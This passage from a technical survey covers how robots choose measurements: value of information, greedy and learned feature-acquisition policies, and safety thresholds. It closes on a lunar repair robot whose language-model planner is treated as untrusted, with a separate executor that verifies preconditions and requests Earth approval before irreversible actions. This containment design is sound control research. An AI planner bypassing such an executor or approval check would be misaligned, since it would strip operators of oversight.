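These figures all assume independent errors, but a second reading often fails for the same reason as the first. If a plank lies across the hole, the arm will touch something solid each time it probes that spot. If every error repeats exactly, the second reading adds no information, but a robot that assumes independence will still raise its estimate from 0.974 to 0.997.

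Partly shared errors can mislead the robot too. Suppose the sensor still misses 10% of holes, but half of these misses come from planks that hide the hole from every reading. After two clear readings, the true probability of safety is 0.986. The robot estimates the risk of a fall at about one in 360 crossings, but the true risk is about one in 70. More readings don't help, because any remaining hole is probably under a plank, where the sensor will keep reading clear. The true probability of safety never reaches 0.99, however many clear readings the robot collects.

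The shared error also lowers the value of the second reading from 1.46 to 0.42, below its cost of 1. For the same cost, the robot would do better to use a sensor that fails for different reasons or to probe from another angle. Its designers need repeated readings of the same real hazards to find out how often errors coincide, since the error rate of a single reading doesn't show this.

### Uncertainty, total cost or a good decision

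A robot with several possible measurements needs a way to rank them. Many systems choose the one that most reduces entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

The expected reduction in entropy is called mutual information. Calculating it requires no payoffs, which is convenient when nobody knows yet what decisions the data will serve. But it can favour a measurement that has no bearing on the robot's decision. Suppose there is also a 0.5 probability of a hole on the puddle's right side, where the robot will not drive. Checking the right side perfectly removes 1 bit of entropy, while checking the robot's own path removes only 0.72. A robot that minimises entropy would check the right side first, even though that measurement is worth 0 points and checking its path is worth 12. The indoor robot that aimed its camera wherever its map was most uncertain,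 and collided in every cluttered loop, had a similar weakness.

In *Active Sensing for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments via Mutual Information Policies*, MacDonald and Smith consider a robot that travels between locations whose connections may be blocked. The robot has a list of possible maps with a probability for each, and moving and sensing both have costs. It chooses its next action by weighing the mutual information of a sensing action against the cost of getting that information. Once further exploration cannot help, it takes the best route it knows. Finding the policy with the lowest expected cost is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. MacDonald and Smith therefore also calculate how far their policy's expected cost could be from the optimum. They tested the policy in simulation, including on a factory floor whose layout could change.

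The second approach is to minimise the expected total cost directly. Ahmad and Yu (2013), in *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, did this for a simulated visual search, using a controller that minimises a combination of delay, effort and wrong answers. They compared it with one controller that maximised information and another that maximised the expected accuracy after the next look. The cost-based controller did particularly well when the best behaviour depended on circumstances such as the penalties for delay and error. The difference grew when they added peripheral vision. Calculating the best policy took a lot of computation, so they also developed approximations. The task had no physical robot or hazard, but it has the same structure as the puddle example. The searcher should look longer when a mistake would be more serious, and a pure information score does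 not account for that.

In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) measure only until one decision would succeed in every case still possible. At the puddle, a robot with one posture that suits both a flat floor and a step could stop measuring once it had ruled out a hole.

The Hyperedge Cutting algorithm first groups the possible cases by which decisions would succeed in them. It then links every combination of groups, up to a fixed size, that no single decision would suit, and weights each link by the product of the groups' probabilities. A test removes links by ruling out cases. At each step, the algorithm picks the test with the largest expected reduction in total link weight. It stops when no links remain, which happens exactly when one decision suits every remaining case.

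In an experiment that applied this method to choosing films, each test was a question about which of two films was closer to the one a user wanted. With eight overlapping categories, the method needed 6.7 questions on average to settle on a suitable category. One-step value of information, which picks the question that most improves an immediate recommendation, needed 10.3.

They then had a robot hand locate a microwave by touch so that it could press a button. The microwave could be in any of 2,000 positions, and the hand could choose from 150 touches and 50 ways of pushing. Over 1,000 trials, with the true position drawn at random from those 2,000, one-step value of information did about as well as their method. Two or three touches were usually enough, and the researchers suggest that looking further ahead gains little in such short tasks.

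The method assumes that tests have no noise, so each result rules out cases with certainty. The hole sensor is noisy, and even a long run of clear readings leaves some probability of a hole. The method also scores each decision only as a success or a failure. If handover counts as a success everywhere, the robot can call the operator every time without taking a reading. If handover counts as a success only where there is a hole, the robot has to keep measuring until it is certain. The prices in the hidden-hole example avoid both extremes, but someone has to set them.

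### When looking one step ahead is enough

Planning a whole sequence of measurements quickly becomes too expensive to compute, so most robots choose the best next measurement and repeat. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which this greedy method is guaranteed to work well. Let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected benefit of measurement $e$ given the results $\psi$ so far. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

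$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \geq \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains all the results in $\psi$ and possibly more. In other words, a measurement never becomes more useful because the robot has learned something else. One of their examples is placing sensors one at a time to cover an area, where some of the sensors may fail. The more ground the working sensors already cover, the less the next one can be expected to add.

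If the expected benefit is also never negative, a greedy policy gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best policy with the same number of measurements. With twice as many measurements, it gets at least 86% of what the best policy achieves with the original number. When measurements differ in cost, the robot picks the one with the most expected benefit per unit of cost. If inaccurate probabilities distort the estimated benefits so much that the robot's choice may be only half as good as the best one available, the guarantee drops from 63% to 39%.

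Value of information often fails to be adaptively submodular. After an alarm at the puddle, the next reading is worth 0 on its own, but if it comes back clear, the one after that is worth about 6.6, so a measurement became more useful after the robot learned something. Golovin and Krause describe an extreme case they call treasure hunting, in which the results reveal the treasure's location only in combination. They prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result anywhere near the best for some problems that lack adaptive submodularity.

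One remedy is to give the greedy method a different score that does have the property. Javdani and colleagues prove that the weight of the links removed is such a score, and this gives them a limit on the number of tests:

$$C_{\text{greedy}} \leq \left(k \ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}} + 1\right) C_{\text{best}}.$$

Here $C$ is the expected number of tests, $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely case, and $k$ is the number of groups in each link, which grows with the overlap between decisions. The limit can be very loose. In the microwave task $k$ was 7, and assuming the 2,000 positions were equally likely, the formula allows about 54 times as many tests as the best policy needs. The good experimental results are therefore much stronger evidence for the method than the guarantee is. Computing the score also takes longer as $k$ grows. In the film task, running time rose from 0.026 seconds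 at $k=2$ to nearly two minutes at $k=5$.

Golovin and Krause's framework also assumes that measuring doesn't change what is being measured. This is more realistic for a camera than for an arm that might break through a crust, or a robot that has to drive onto the ground to test it. Even where the guarantee holds, it only limits how much benefit the robot loses by measuring in a poor order. The probability of a fall still depends on the sensor model and the rule for crossing.

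### Whether to price safety

In the hidden-hole example, a fall is a penalty to be weighed against rewards. Many roboticists instead make safety a constraint that no reward can outweigh. The flipper controller does this with its threshold, and MacDonald and Smith go further by letting their robot use a connection only if the probability that it is clear equals one. This works when sensors make no errors, and they treat faulty sensors as a separate extension. With the noisy hole sensor, the robot could never cross under this rule.

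The main argument for assigning a numerical penalty to a fall is that any threshold already implies one. Choosing 0.99 at the puddle implies a penalty of 1,490 points, and a designer who would reject that figure should reject the threshold too. Raiffa and Schlaifer complain that statisticians regard conventional cut-offs such as 5% and 95% with "superstitious awe" instead of working out what the consequences justify. A fixed threshold also doesn't depend on how bad the alternative is, so it may strand a robot somewhere more dangerous than the puddle. Because it applies to one action at a time, the risk still adds up over many crossings.

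The argument for a constraint is that point values are hard to set correctly and errors in them can be dangerous. If reaching the other side were worth 1,000 points instead of 10, the formula would lower the threshold from 0.864 to 0.086, and the robot should cross even though it would probably fall in. The arithmetic is correct, but few people would accept the result if the 100 points stood for an injury to a bystander who gains nothing from the crossing. The researchers who built the flipper controller later separated safety from reward because they were unsure how to weight the two.

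How much the choice between a threshold and prices matters depends on the cost of measuring. When a reading costs 1 point, the robot takes a second reading after a first clear one under either approach. A threshold of 0.99 requires the second reading because one clear reading gives only 0.974, and with prices the second reading is worth more than it costs.

Suppose each reading carries a 3-point penalty. After one clear reading, even perfect information would be worth only 2.44 points, so the robot that weighs a reading's value against its penalty crosses without taking another. Over 1,000 such puddles, it falls into about 20 holes. A robot that insists on two clear readings, and hands over after any alarm, falls into about 2 but scores about 1,200 points lower, even when each fall loses 100 points. If a fall should really lose more than about 167 points, the stricter robot scores higher.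 A designer could easily be wrong by that much about a fall that the robot cannot undo, such as one that ends a mission.

This favours a fixed threshold for irreversible actions, justified by a calculation across the plausible range of costs. Costs can then determine which measurements to take and when to give up and call the operator. But a robot with a threshold of 0.99 has to plan at least two readings ahead. No single reading could take it past the threshold, so a robot that planned only one reading ahead would value each reading at 0 and call the operator without measuring.

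## Choosing the next measurement: random, ranked and learned policies

A robot with several missing measurements needs a measurement policy, a rule for deciding from what it already knows what to measure next or whether to stop. The rescue robot keeps touching the ground with its arm until at least one flipper configuration passes the safety threshold or no empty cells remain. Choosing which cell to touch next is harder than deciding when to stop, since a map with its front half missing has 50 empty cells. Pecka and colleagues tried three policies.

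### Picking a cell at random

The simplest policy picks any empty cell with equal probability. It needs no training, but it can waste many touches. If $k$ of the $n$ empty cells matter and the robot has to measure all $k$, random picking takes on average

$$\frac{k(n+1)}{k+1}$$

touches. With 50 empty cells, this comes to 25.5 touches if one cell matters and about 41 if four do. With only four empty cells, one of which matters, the average is 2.5, so a cleverer policy could save at most a touch or two.

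The formula overstates the waste at a puddle. Neighbouring heights tend to be similar, so a touch that misses the important cell by 10 cm still provides some information about it.

### Ranking cells by relevance

The second policy uses the Gaussian processes that Pecka and colleagues trained to predict $q$, one for each configuration. A Gaussian process bases its prediction on recorded states that resemble the current one, and a formula called a kernel measures the resemblance. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

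$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_d \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\right),$$

where $x_d$ is one value in the state, such as the height of one cell, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. Training fits a separate length $\ell_d$ for each value. If $\ell_d$ is small, a slight change in that height is enough to make two states count as different, so the prediction depends strongly on it. If $\ell_d$ is very large, the height hardly affects the prediction. This technique is called automatic relevance determination, and it costs nothing extra because training produces the lengths anyway.

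When no configuration passes the threshold, the robot picks the one with the highest mean $q$ and touches the empty cell with the smallest length in that configuration's Gaussian process.

The lengths don't change after training, so as long as the same configuration has the highest mean, the robot works down a fixed list whatever the arm finds. The list also doesn't account for how uncertain each height is, so the robot may touch a cell whose height it could have guessed from neighbouring cells.

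Another weakness is that the configuration with the highest mean may not be the closest to passing. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.8, the L-shape has a mean of 3 and a safety measure of 0.6, and the V-shape has a mean of 1 and a safety measure of 0.79. One touch with a favorable result might get the V-shape past the threshold, but the robot will choose cells that matter for the L-shape.

### Learning from hidden heights

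The third policy comes from Q-learning, which also trained the flipper controller. Each action touches one cell, and the state includes all the measurements so far and a record of which cells are still empty. The reward is zero until the sequence of touches ends, and then it is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of touches.

Real terrain with natural gaps is hard to collect in quantity, so the researchers took recorded maps and hid some of the heights. A simulated touch revealed the recorded height. They first ran thousands of simulated sequences, or roll-outs, in which the software picked cells at random, then used these to train a regression forest to predict the eventual reward of touching each cell. This forest is separate from the ones that choose the flipper configuration.

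In later rounds, the software followed the learned policy for about half of its picks and chose the rest at random, and the researchers updated the policy after each round. They took this approach from DAgger, a method that collects training data in the situations that a learned policy leads to. Random roll-outs rarely contain a run of five well-chosen touches, so a policy trained only on them would have little experience of what to do after such a run. The random picks keep the software trying cells that the current policy undervalues.

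The researchers wanted to minimise the number of touches, but a reward of $1/n$ doesn't quite do that. A policy that always needs four touches gets a reward of 0.25. One that needs a single touch half the time and 20 touches the other half averages 10.5 touches but gets a higher average reward of 0.525, so Q-learning would learn the second policy. Subtracting one point per touch would fix this.

The reward also counts touches and ignores how long the arm takes. Suppose each touch takes 4 seconds and the arm moves 10 cm per second. Once the arm has reached the first cell, touching three cells spaced 80 cm apart takes 28 seconds. Touching five neighbouring cells in a row, spaced 10 cm apart, takes 24 seconds but earns a lower reward because it uses more touches.

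The reward also does not distinguish between finding a safe configuration and running out of cells. This does little harm on a single map, because the robot can run out only by touching every empty cell, which earns the lowest reward possible on that map. But if no configuration is safe, every order of touches earns the same reward, so the policy never learns to recognise such terrain, where the robot should call the operator early.

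A subtler risk is that the robot earns the reward for passing the threshold whether or not the configuration is safe. This matters because the forests only approximate the safety measure after each set of touches, so a policy trained to pass quickly may learn to touch the cells that make the estimate too optimistic. A person had labelled whether each configuration was permitted in each test state. With such labels for the training states too, the researchers could have rewarded a roll-out only when the configuration that passed was also permitted.

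### The comparison on recorded terrain

To compare the policies, Pecka and colleagues hid the front half of each map in a set of test recordings and again simulated the touches. After each touch, they measured the success rate, which is the share of states in which the controller preferred a permitted configuration. They kept simulating touches even after a configuration had passed the threshold, to see how much the additional measurements would help.

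The regression forests with the learned policy had the highest success rate. The Gaussian processes with the squared exponential kernel had the lowest, but choosing measurements by relevance ranking rather than at random improved their results considerably. A second set of Gaussian processes, with a kernel that generalises better, did better overall and gained only a little from the ranking.

Success depended on the predictor as well as on which cells the robot touched. With fewer than 15 touches, the better Gaussian processes had a higher success rate than the forests with random touches. A team whose robot needs too many touches might therefore try improving the predictor before training a policy.

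The learned policy was trained to get a configuration past the threshold in as few touches as possible, but the experiment did not directly test this. The success rate doesn't depend on the threshold, so a robot could prefer a permitted configuration early on and still have to keep touching because that configuration's safety measure was below the threshold. The arm also never moved in this comparison, so the results don't show how much time the learned policy would save.

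### Active feature acquisition

Machine-learning researchers study the same choice under the name active feature acquisition. A feature is any input to a prediction, such as a blood test or the height of a cell. For each new case, the software acquires features one at a time, and then predicts a label, such as a diagnosis. Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, write the usual aim as

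$$\min_{f,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(x_\pi), y\big) + \alpha\, c(\pi)\right] \quad \text{with} \quad c(\pi) \le B \text{ in every case}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $x_\pi$ is the set of features it acquires, and $c(\pi)$ is their total cost. The predictor $f$ predicts the label $y$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. $\alpha$ sets the weight given to cost, and $B$ is the limit on total cost for any one case. Most methods train on complete records, hiding values and revealing them on request, as Pecka and colleagues did with their maps.

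Many of the methods are greedy. At each step, they acquire the feature with the most expected information about the label per unit of cost:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{I(y; x_a \mid x_S)}{c_a},$$

where $x_S$ is what the software has measured so far and $I$ is the mutual information. Some greedy methods use a generative model, which produces plausible values for the missing features so that the software can work out how informative each one would be. Others train a network to estimate the information, or to name the best feature directly.

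Reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, can instead account for the whole sequence of measurements. They learn from recorded cases which early choices lead to good predictions at low cost.

### Where greedy choice falls short

A greedy policy undervalues a measurement whose only use is to show what to measure next. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with $d$ binary features and an indicator of which one equals the label. The best policy reads the indicator and then the feature it points to, which takes two measurements. But the indicator alone provides no information about the label, so a greedy policy starts with one of the other features and needs $3 - 1/d$ measurements on average, or 2.9 when there are ten features.

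The loss here is less than one measurement, but it can be much larger. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an artificial dataset in which one context feature shows which of several blocks of features is informative. With $m$ blocks and no noise, a greedy policy needs $13(2m+1)/16$ measurements on average, while the best policy needs 3.25 for any $m \geq 2$. The greedy policy therefore needs about 5.7 measurements with three blocks and about 8.9 with five.

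At a puddle, the context feature might be a touch that shows which way a submerged kerb runs. The touch may leave every configuration below the threshold, but the robot can use the kerb's direction to choose which cells to check next.

Norcliffe and colleagues also criticise entropy as a measure of progress towards a single answer. Suppose one measurement would leave probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three possible labels, and another would leave 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The first result has lower entropy (1 bit against 1.18 bits), but the second gives a clearer favourite. A robot that acts only when one label's probability reaches 0.65 could act only after the second measurement.

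SEFA is designed to account for the features it hasn't measured yet. One part of its network turns each feature, measured or not, into a few random numbers, and another part predicts the label from all of these numbers. To choose the next feature to measure, the software draws many sets of these random numbers. For each set, it calculates how much a small change in each feature's numbers would change the probability of each label. It then averages these effects, giving more weight to the more likely labels, and measures the feature with the largest average.

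Norcliffe and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks with eleven features, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others matter. They counted how many features each method acquired before it had all the relevant ones:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SEFA | 4.02 | 4.10 | 5.08 |
| Greedy (DIME) | 4.08 | 4.58 | 5.67 |
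| Reinforcement learning (Opportunistic RL) | 4.20 | 4.85 | 5.85 |
| Same order every time | 6.01 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| Greedy with a generative model (EDDI) | 9.20 | 9.21 | 9.79 |
| Random | 9.48 | 9.50 | 9.99 |

The results for random choice match the formula for random touches. In the third task, five of the eleven features matter, so the formula predicts 10 acquisitions.

SEFA's designers built the tasks around the kind of structure that greedy methods miss, so the tasks favor SEFA. Even so, the better greedy method needed at most about 0.6 more features than SEFA. EDDI's poor result shows that a greedy policy performs badly when its estimates of information are poor.

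On real data, the differences between methods were often small. One task was to distinguish two kinds of neutrino in the MiniBooNE dataset, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the acquisition process, SEFA scored highest at 0.957. A fixed order came second at 0.954, ahead of every other method that adapted to the case. Random choice scored 0.912, better than two methods based on generative models, which scored 0.881 and 0.842.

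SEFA handles only classification, but the flipper controller predicts a continuous $q$. To use SEFA, the robot would have to classify each configuration as safe or unsafe.

### Learning from other tasks and from an oracle

Most of these methods need a new model for each task. *Learning-To-Measure* (Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on many tasks so that it can choose features for a new task without retraining. The model receives recorded examples from the new task, which may have missing values, and the measurements taken so far in the current case. It then predicts the label and picks the next feature to measure. For a robot, the examples could be a few dozen drives over a new kind of terrain.

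The researchers compared their model with two greedy methods and a reinforcement-learning method, each trained separately on the task being tested. They scored predictions by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Their model had a lower loss than these methods across the datasets, and its advantage was largest when the data had few examples and many gaps.

In another test, on 200 artificial tasks, a version of the model trained to look one step further ahead did better than a greedy version. It did better both on tasks where some features were useful only in pairs and on tasks where greedy choice should have been enough.

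Performance depended on how closely the training tasks resembled the new one. A model trained only on artificial data still beat random choice, a weak baseline, on real data. The method also assumes that the values already measured explain why others are missing. That is doubtful at a puddle, where the laser fails to measure a cell's height partly because of the height itself.

Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, make fuller use of complete training records. These records contain both the hidden values and the correct label, so the software can calculate which feature would most improve the prediction. The researchers call this calculation an oracle and train a policy to imitate its ranking using only the values measured so far. On records of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, the policy achieved 90% of the possible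 gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of acquiring every feature.

They tested how much the oracle mattered by replacing it with weaker teachers. Average accuracy on the glioma records was 81.0% with the full oracle, 80.0% with a teacher that saw the hidden values but not the label, and 76.7% with one that ranked features at random. Accuracy varied by about four percentage points between splits of the data, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that seeing the label helps.

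A policy can't copy the oracle exactly, because the oracle's choice depends on values unavailable to the policy. Meng and colleagues estimate that even the best policy could match only 30% to 53% of the oracle's choices, depending on the dataset.

The rescue robot's recordings would suit this approach. For each map with hidden cells, the software could reveal each hidden cell in turn and calculate which touch most improves the estimate of whether each configuration is permitted. This would give the policy a useful training signal for every touch instead of a single reward at the end. But this oracle looks only one measurement ahead, so it would miss the touch that reveals the direction of the kerb.

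### When simpler policies are enough

Schütz and colleagues compared ten methods on eleven datasets, using the same predictor for every method in their main results. When the number of measurements was not fixed in advance, greedy methods were often among the best. Looking ahead clearly helped on three datasets: a clinical trial, pictures of clothing and the artificial data with a context feature. AACO, the method that did well on all three, plans ahead using complete records rather than reinforcement learning.

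The benchmark's several reinforcement-learning methods were less reliable, and their results often varied widely between runs. Schütz and colleagues examined four methods' choices on the context data. Only one, a reinforcement-learning method, had learned to read the context feature consistently, though not always first. Another reinforcement-learning method never read it.

When the number of measurements per case was fixed, using the same list of features for every case ranked near the top on three datasets (diabetes, bank marketing and intensive care). Choosing features case by case was much better on others, including the clinical trial. Norcliffe and colleagues' MiniBooNE result fits this pattern. Adapting the order to each case gains little when the same few features matter in every case.

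The evidence on generative models is mixed. EDDI performed close to random in Norcliffe and colleagues' three artificial tasks, but Schütz and colleagues found it not much worse than the other greedy methods. Their finding also contrasts with the papers that introduced two of those methods. Schütz and colleagues suggest that different datasets or their tuning of EDDI's generative model may explain the contrast with those papers.

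Better learning methods may narrow the gap. In *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026) train a policy on whole sequences of measurements. They temporarily let the software acquire fractions of a feature so they can calculate how a small change in the policy would affect the final result. On 12 datasets, they report more stable results than earlier methods that look ahead. They also report that their policy did better than greedy methods where some features have only delayed value, and was merely competitive elsewhere. They note that a greedy policy may be the best possible when no feature has delayed value, but can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy when some do.

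They also warn about unfair comparisons. A policy that can take more measurements on difficult cases and fewer on easy ones can do better than one with a fixed limit per case, even if both take the same number on average. If researchers compare a new flexible method with an old fixed-limit one, they may credit the new method with an advantage that comes from the flexible limit. The rescue robot already varies its number of touches, because it stops as soon as a configuration passes.

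A policy that learns when to stop measuring can stop too early. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) compares methods on clinical data with a budget of \$30 per patient, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. A greedy rule that took costs into account did best, with 44.6% accuracy after an average of 11.5 measurements. The DIME method stopped early for 97% of patients, after an average of 0.4 measurements, and was right only 14.8% of the time. The rescue robot's separate safety threshold prevents this failure, since the robot can't act just because the policy has stopped measuring.

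### What changes on a robot

Active feature acquisition usually assigns each feature a fixed cost, so the cost of a set is the same in any order. Aronsson and colleagues mention robotics as a setting where measurements take power, time or motion, but the cost of a movement depends on where the robot already is. For a sequence of touches $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the total is closer to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} c(a_t \mid a_{t-1}),$$

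where $c(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$ is the cost of touching cell $a_t$ when the arm starts from the previous cell and $a_0$ is its starting position. Suppose the arm is at one end of a line and has to touch cells 10 cm and 100 cm away. If it takes the near cell first, it travels 100 cm. If it takes the far cell first, it travels 190 cm.

The policy therefore needs the arm's position as an input, and training should penalize the time taken instead of the number of touches. Dividing expected information by travel time can also go wrong, because a greedy policy may measure a cluster of nearby, slightly informative cells before the distant cell that would have resolved the uncertainty.

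The robot may also learn something on the way to a measurement. In *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, Lopes and Montesano (2014) contrast choosing the most informative places while ignoring the journey with choosing a whole path, which takes into account both the travel required and the information gathered along the way. For an arm with a camera at its end, planning the whole path could favour a slightly longer route with a better view of the water's edge.

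Most acquisition methods also differ in their goal, which is to identify the one correct label. Pecka and colleagues point out that their robot only has to find one of possibly several suitable configurations. The label should therefore be whether a configuration is safe, and the threshold should determine when to stop measuring.

Robots also rarely collect complete records. If each of the 100 cells in a map had an independent 5% chance of being missing, only about 0.6% of maps would be complete, and discarding the rest would waste almost all the data. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of records needed when incomplete ones are discarded can grow exponentially with the number of features. If a generative model fills the gaps instead, the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of measurements the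 policy may take.

Rezvan and colleagues also find that when data are missing completely at random, the apparent value of a single measurement stays the same, but the apparent value of a sequence of measurements can fall. Training on incomplete maps could therefore make a policy too short-sighted. Evaluating a policy on stored data with gaps can introduce further bias, a problem that *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) addresses.

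### Choosing a policy

For a small gap, random choice is good enough, and the robot may save more time by touching the cells in an order that keeps the arm's path short. Random choice is also useful for collecting the first training data and as a baseline, since a learned policy is worth the effort only if it clearly beats random choice on new terrain.

A fixed ranking suits a robot that repeatedly meets the same kind of gap, such as missing cells directly in front of its tracks. The ranking needs little data, and engineers can check it before the robot uses it and plan an efficient arm movement for the first few cells. The benchmark results suggest that a fixed ranking can be hard to beat when the same measurements matter nearly every time.

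A greedy policy is a sensible default when the important cells differ from place to place, provided that the predictor is well calibrated and a single touch could change the decision. The second condition is not met in the hidden-hole example with a threshold of 0.99.

When one touch isn't enough, the robot has to plan a sequence of touches. It can calculate the best sequence directly if there are only a few possible touches. For a map with 50 empty cells, a learned policy becomes attractive, but training it requires many recorded maps and a reward that reflects arm time and the true safety of the chosen configuration. The gaps in the training maps should also resemble real ones. A policy trained only on maps with the front half hidden may choose poorly when a puddle hides a narrow strip under one track.

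## Verifying conditions before an action that cannot be undone

At the puddle, the robot acts as soon as one posture passes the safety threshold, so some risk always remains. Before an action it cannot undo, a robot can instead check every condition the action depends on. Huang and colleagues tested this stricter rule in simulation on their lunar repair robot, which works at an outpost near the south pole.

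In the motivating mission, a breaker on a power unit has tripped. The robot resets it, but it trips again within seconds because a module inside the unit has failed. The inventory record lists a spare, but the spare doesn't work either. Other units that are still energized contain working modules of the right type. Removing one ruins the connector, so flight rules require approval from Earth. An answer takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the lunar horizon.

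The robot's planner is a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which receives the goal and a list of the robot's skills and picks the next step. It can diagnose faults that no engineer foresaw, but it can also rely on false information. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes another robot controlled by a language model, and its subtitle calls the approach "Flexible but still Fragile". Huang and colleagues treat the planner as untrusted. It may propose any step, but a separate program, the executor, decides whether the robot takes it.

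### Cautious and optimistic planners

Planners describe an action by its effects and its preconditions, the facts that must hold for the action to work. When some facts are unknown, planning for every combination of them quickly becomes too slow. Faster planners guess the unknown facts, plan as if the guesses were right, and plan again when an observation contradicts them. These planners differ in whether they let the robot act on a guess.

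In *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning*, Bonet and Geffner (2011) describe the K-planner, which makes optimistic assumptions but acts on them cautiously. For example, it might assume that a lost object is in the nearest room and send the robot there, but the robot picks up the object only after seeing it. They prove that the method reaches the goal in a certain class of problems, provided that the robot can never enter a state from which it cannot reach the others. They admit that planning on optimistic assumptions is not always good, especially "when backing up is impossible or not feasible". SDR, the planner Brafman and Shani describe in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, similarly follows each plan only as long as this is safe, and then replans.

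*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes an optimistic planner for actions with chance outcomes. The planner ignores the probabilities, and its later version plans as though the robot could choose how each action turns out. The earlier version won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, but neither version tries to avoid actions that risk a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. Both failed in most trials on the 2004 problems where dead ends mattered. The later version did much better on the 2006 problems, partly because many of them required less care.

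Earlier researchers also looked for a compromise between the optimistic and cautious rules. Albore and Bertoli (2004), in *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains*, build plans on assumptions but make sure that a monitor detects any false assumption that endangers success. Shtutland, Shmaryahu and colleagues (2023), in *Unavoidable deadends in deterministic partially observable contingent planning*, study problems where no plan avoids every dead end, so the robot can reach its goal from only some of the possible starting states. Huang and colleagues apply the optimistic rule to reversible actions and the cautious rule to irreversible ones.

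### The rule and the knowledge state

The executor keeps a *knowledge state*, which marks each fact as true, false or undecided. Under every rule, the robot may take an action if all its preconditions are true, and may not take it if any is false. The rules differ only when a precondition is undecided:

| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (from the K-planner) | Measure first | Measure first |
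| Optimistic (from FF-Replan) | Act | Act |
| Asymmetric (Huang and colleagues) | Act, but try each guess only once | Measure first |

Suppose the record lists a spare part on a certain shelf. Under the asymmetric rule, the robot may reach for it without checking, because it would lose only a little time if the shelf were empty. If the attempt fails, the robot has to measure before it acts on the same guess again.

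The knowledge state starts with only facts that the researchers trust, such as surveyed positions and driving routes. The planner receives the inventory record as a list of guesses, but the executor never copies those guesses or the planner's assertions into the knowledge state. An error in the record can therefore send the robot to the wrong shelf, but it can't cause a precondition to be marked as true.

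The executor updates the knowledge state only from sensor readings. After each action, it compares the readings with the intended effects and judges each effect verified, refuted or unverified. For example, when the robot puts an item on a stand, the effect is verified only if the camera sees the item there. If the stand is out of view, the effect is unverified, and the executor marks the fact undecided even if it was known before. If the executor had to judge every effect true or false, it would sometimes record a false success.

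### The cheapest set of measurements

When the planner proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, the executor looks for the cheapest measurements that would settle all of them. Let $U$ be the set of undecided preconditions and $t$ the current time. Each measurement $\sigma$ takes a time $c(\sigma)$ and has to start by a deadline $w_\sigma$, which may be infinite. The executor finds the sequence with the lowest total,

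$$c^*(U,t) = \min_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(\sigma_i),$$

among those that together settle everything in $U$ and start every measurement on time:

$$t + \sum_{j<i} c(\sigma_j) \le w_{\sigma_i} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

So few preconditions are usually undecided that the executor can simply try every possibility.

One of the two irreversible actions in the study is handing over cargo, which locks the item in place at its destination. The robot must first know that it is holding the right item and that the destination is free. Reading the serial plate at a stand takes 5.7 s and shows whether the stand is occupied and by what. Checking a held item takes 153.6 s because the robot has to put the item down, read its plate and pick it up again. The wrist camera takes only 0.02 s, but it shows only whether the gripper is holding something. If both facts are unknown, the fastest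 set of measurements is a plate read and a held-item check, which together take 159.3 s.

Suppose this handover also needed approval from Earth, which takes 308.5 s to obtain. The three measurements would then take 467.8 s in total. If Earth sets 925 s after the mission starts, the robot has to request approval by 616.5 s to get an answer in time. When the planner proposes the handover at 500 s, the robot can't begin with the held-item check, because that would end at 653.6 s, too late to send the request. If it requests approval first, the answer arrives at 808.5 s and the robot can then take the other two measurements. When the planner proposes the handover at 620 s, no order works, and the robot has to hold.

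Huang and colleagues also treat human approval as a measurement, since Earth's approval is undecided until the robot requests it. A request takes 308.5 s, including 300 s for a flight controller's review and 4.27 s in each direction for the signal and its processing. The executor needs no separate rule for approvals, because the check that stops the robot from handing over cargo at an unread stand also stops it from pulling out a module before Earth answers. If the planner sends the request early, the robot can keep working while it waits.

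This treatment assumes that the answer is fixed from the start and that a refusal is final. It also leaves out whether the flight controller has the information needed to decide well.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the safety theorem, the robot never takes an irreversible action with a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the record is. The proof shows that the knowledge state is correct at every step. It starts out correct, each conclusive reading adds a correct value, and an inconclusive reading adds only "undecided", so any precondition marked true is true.

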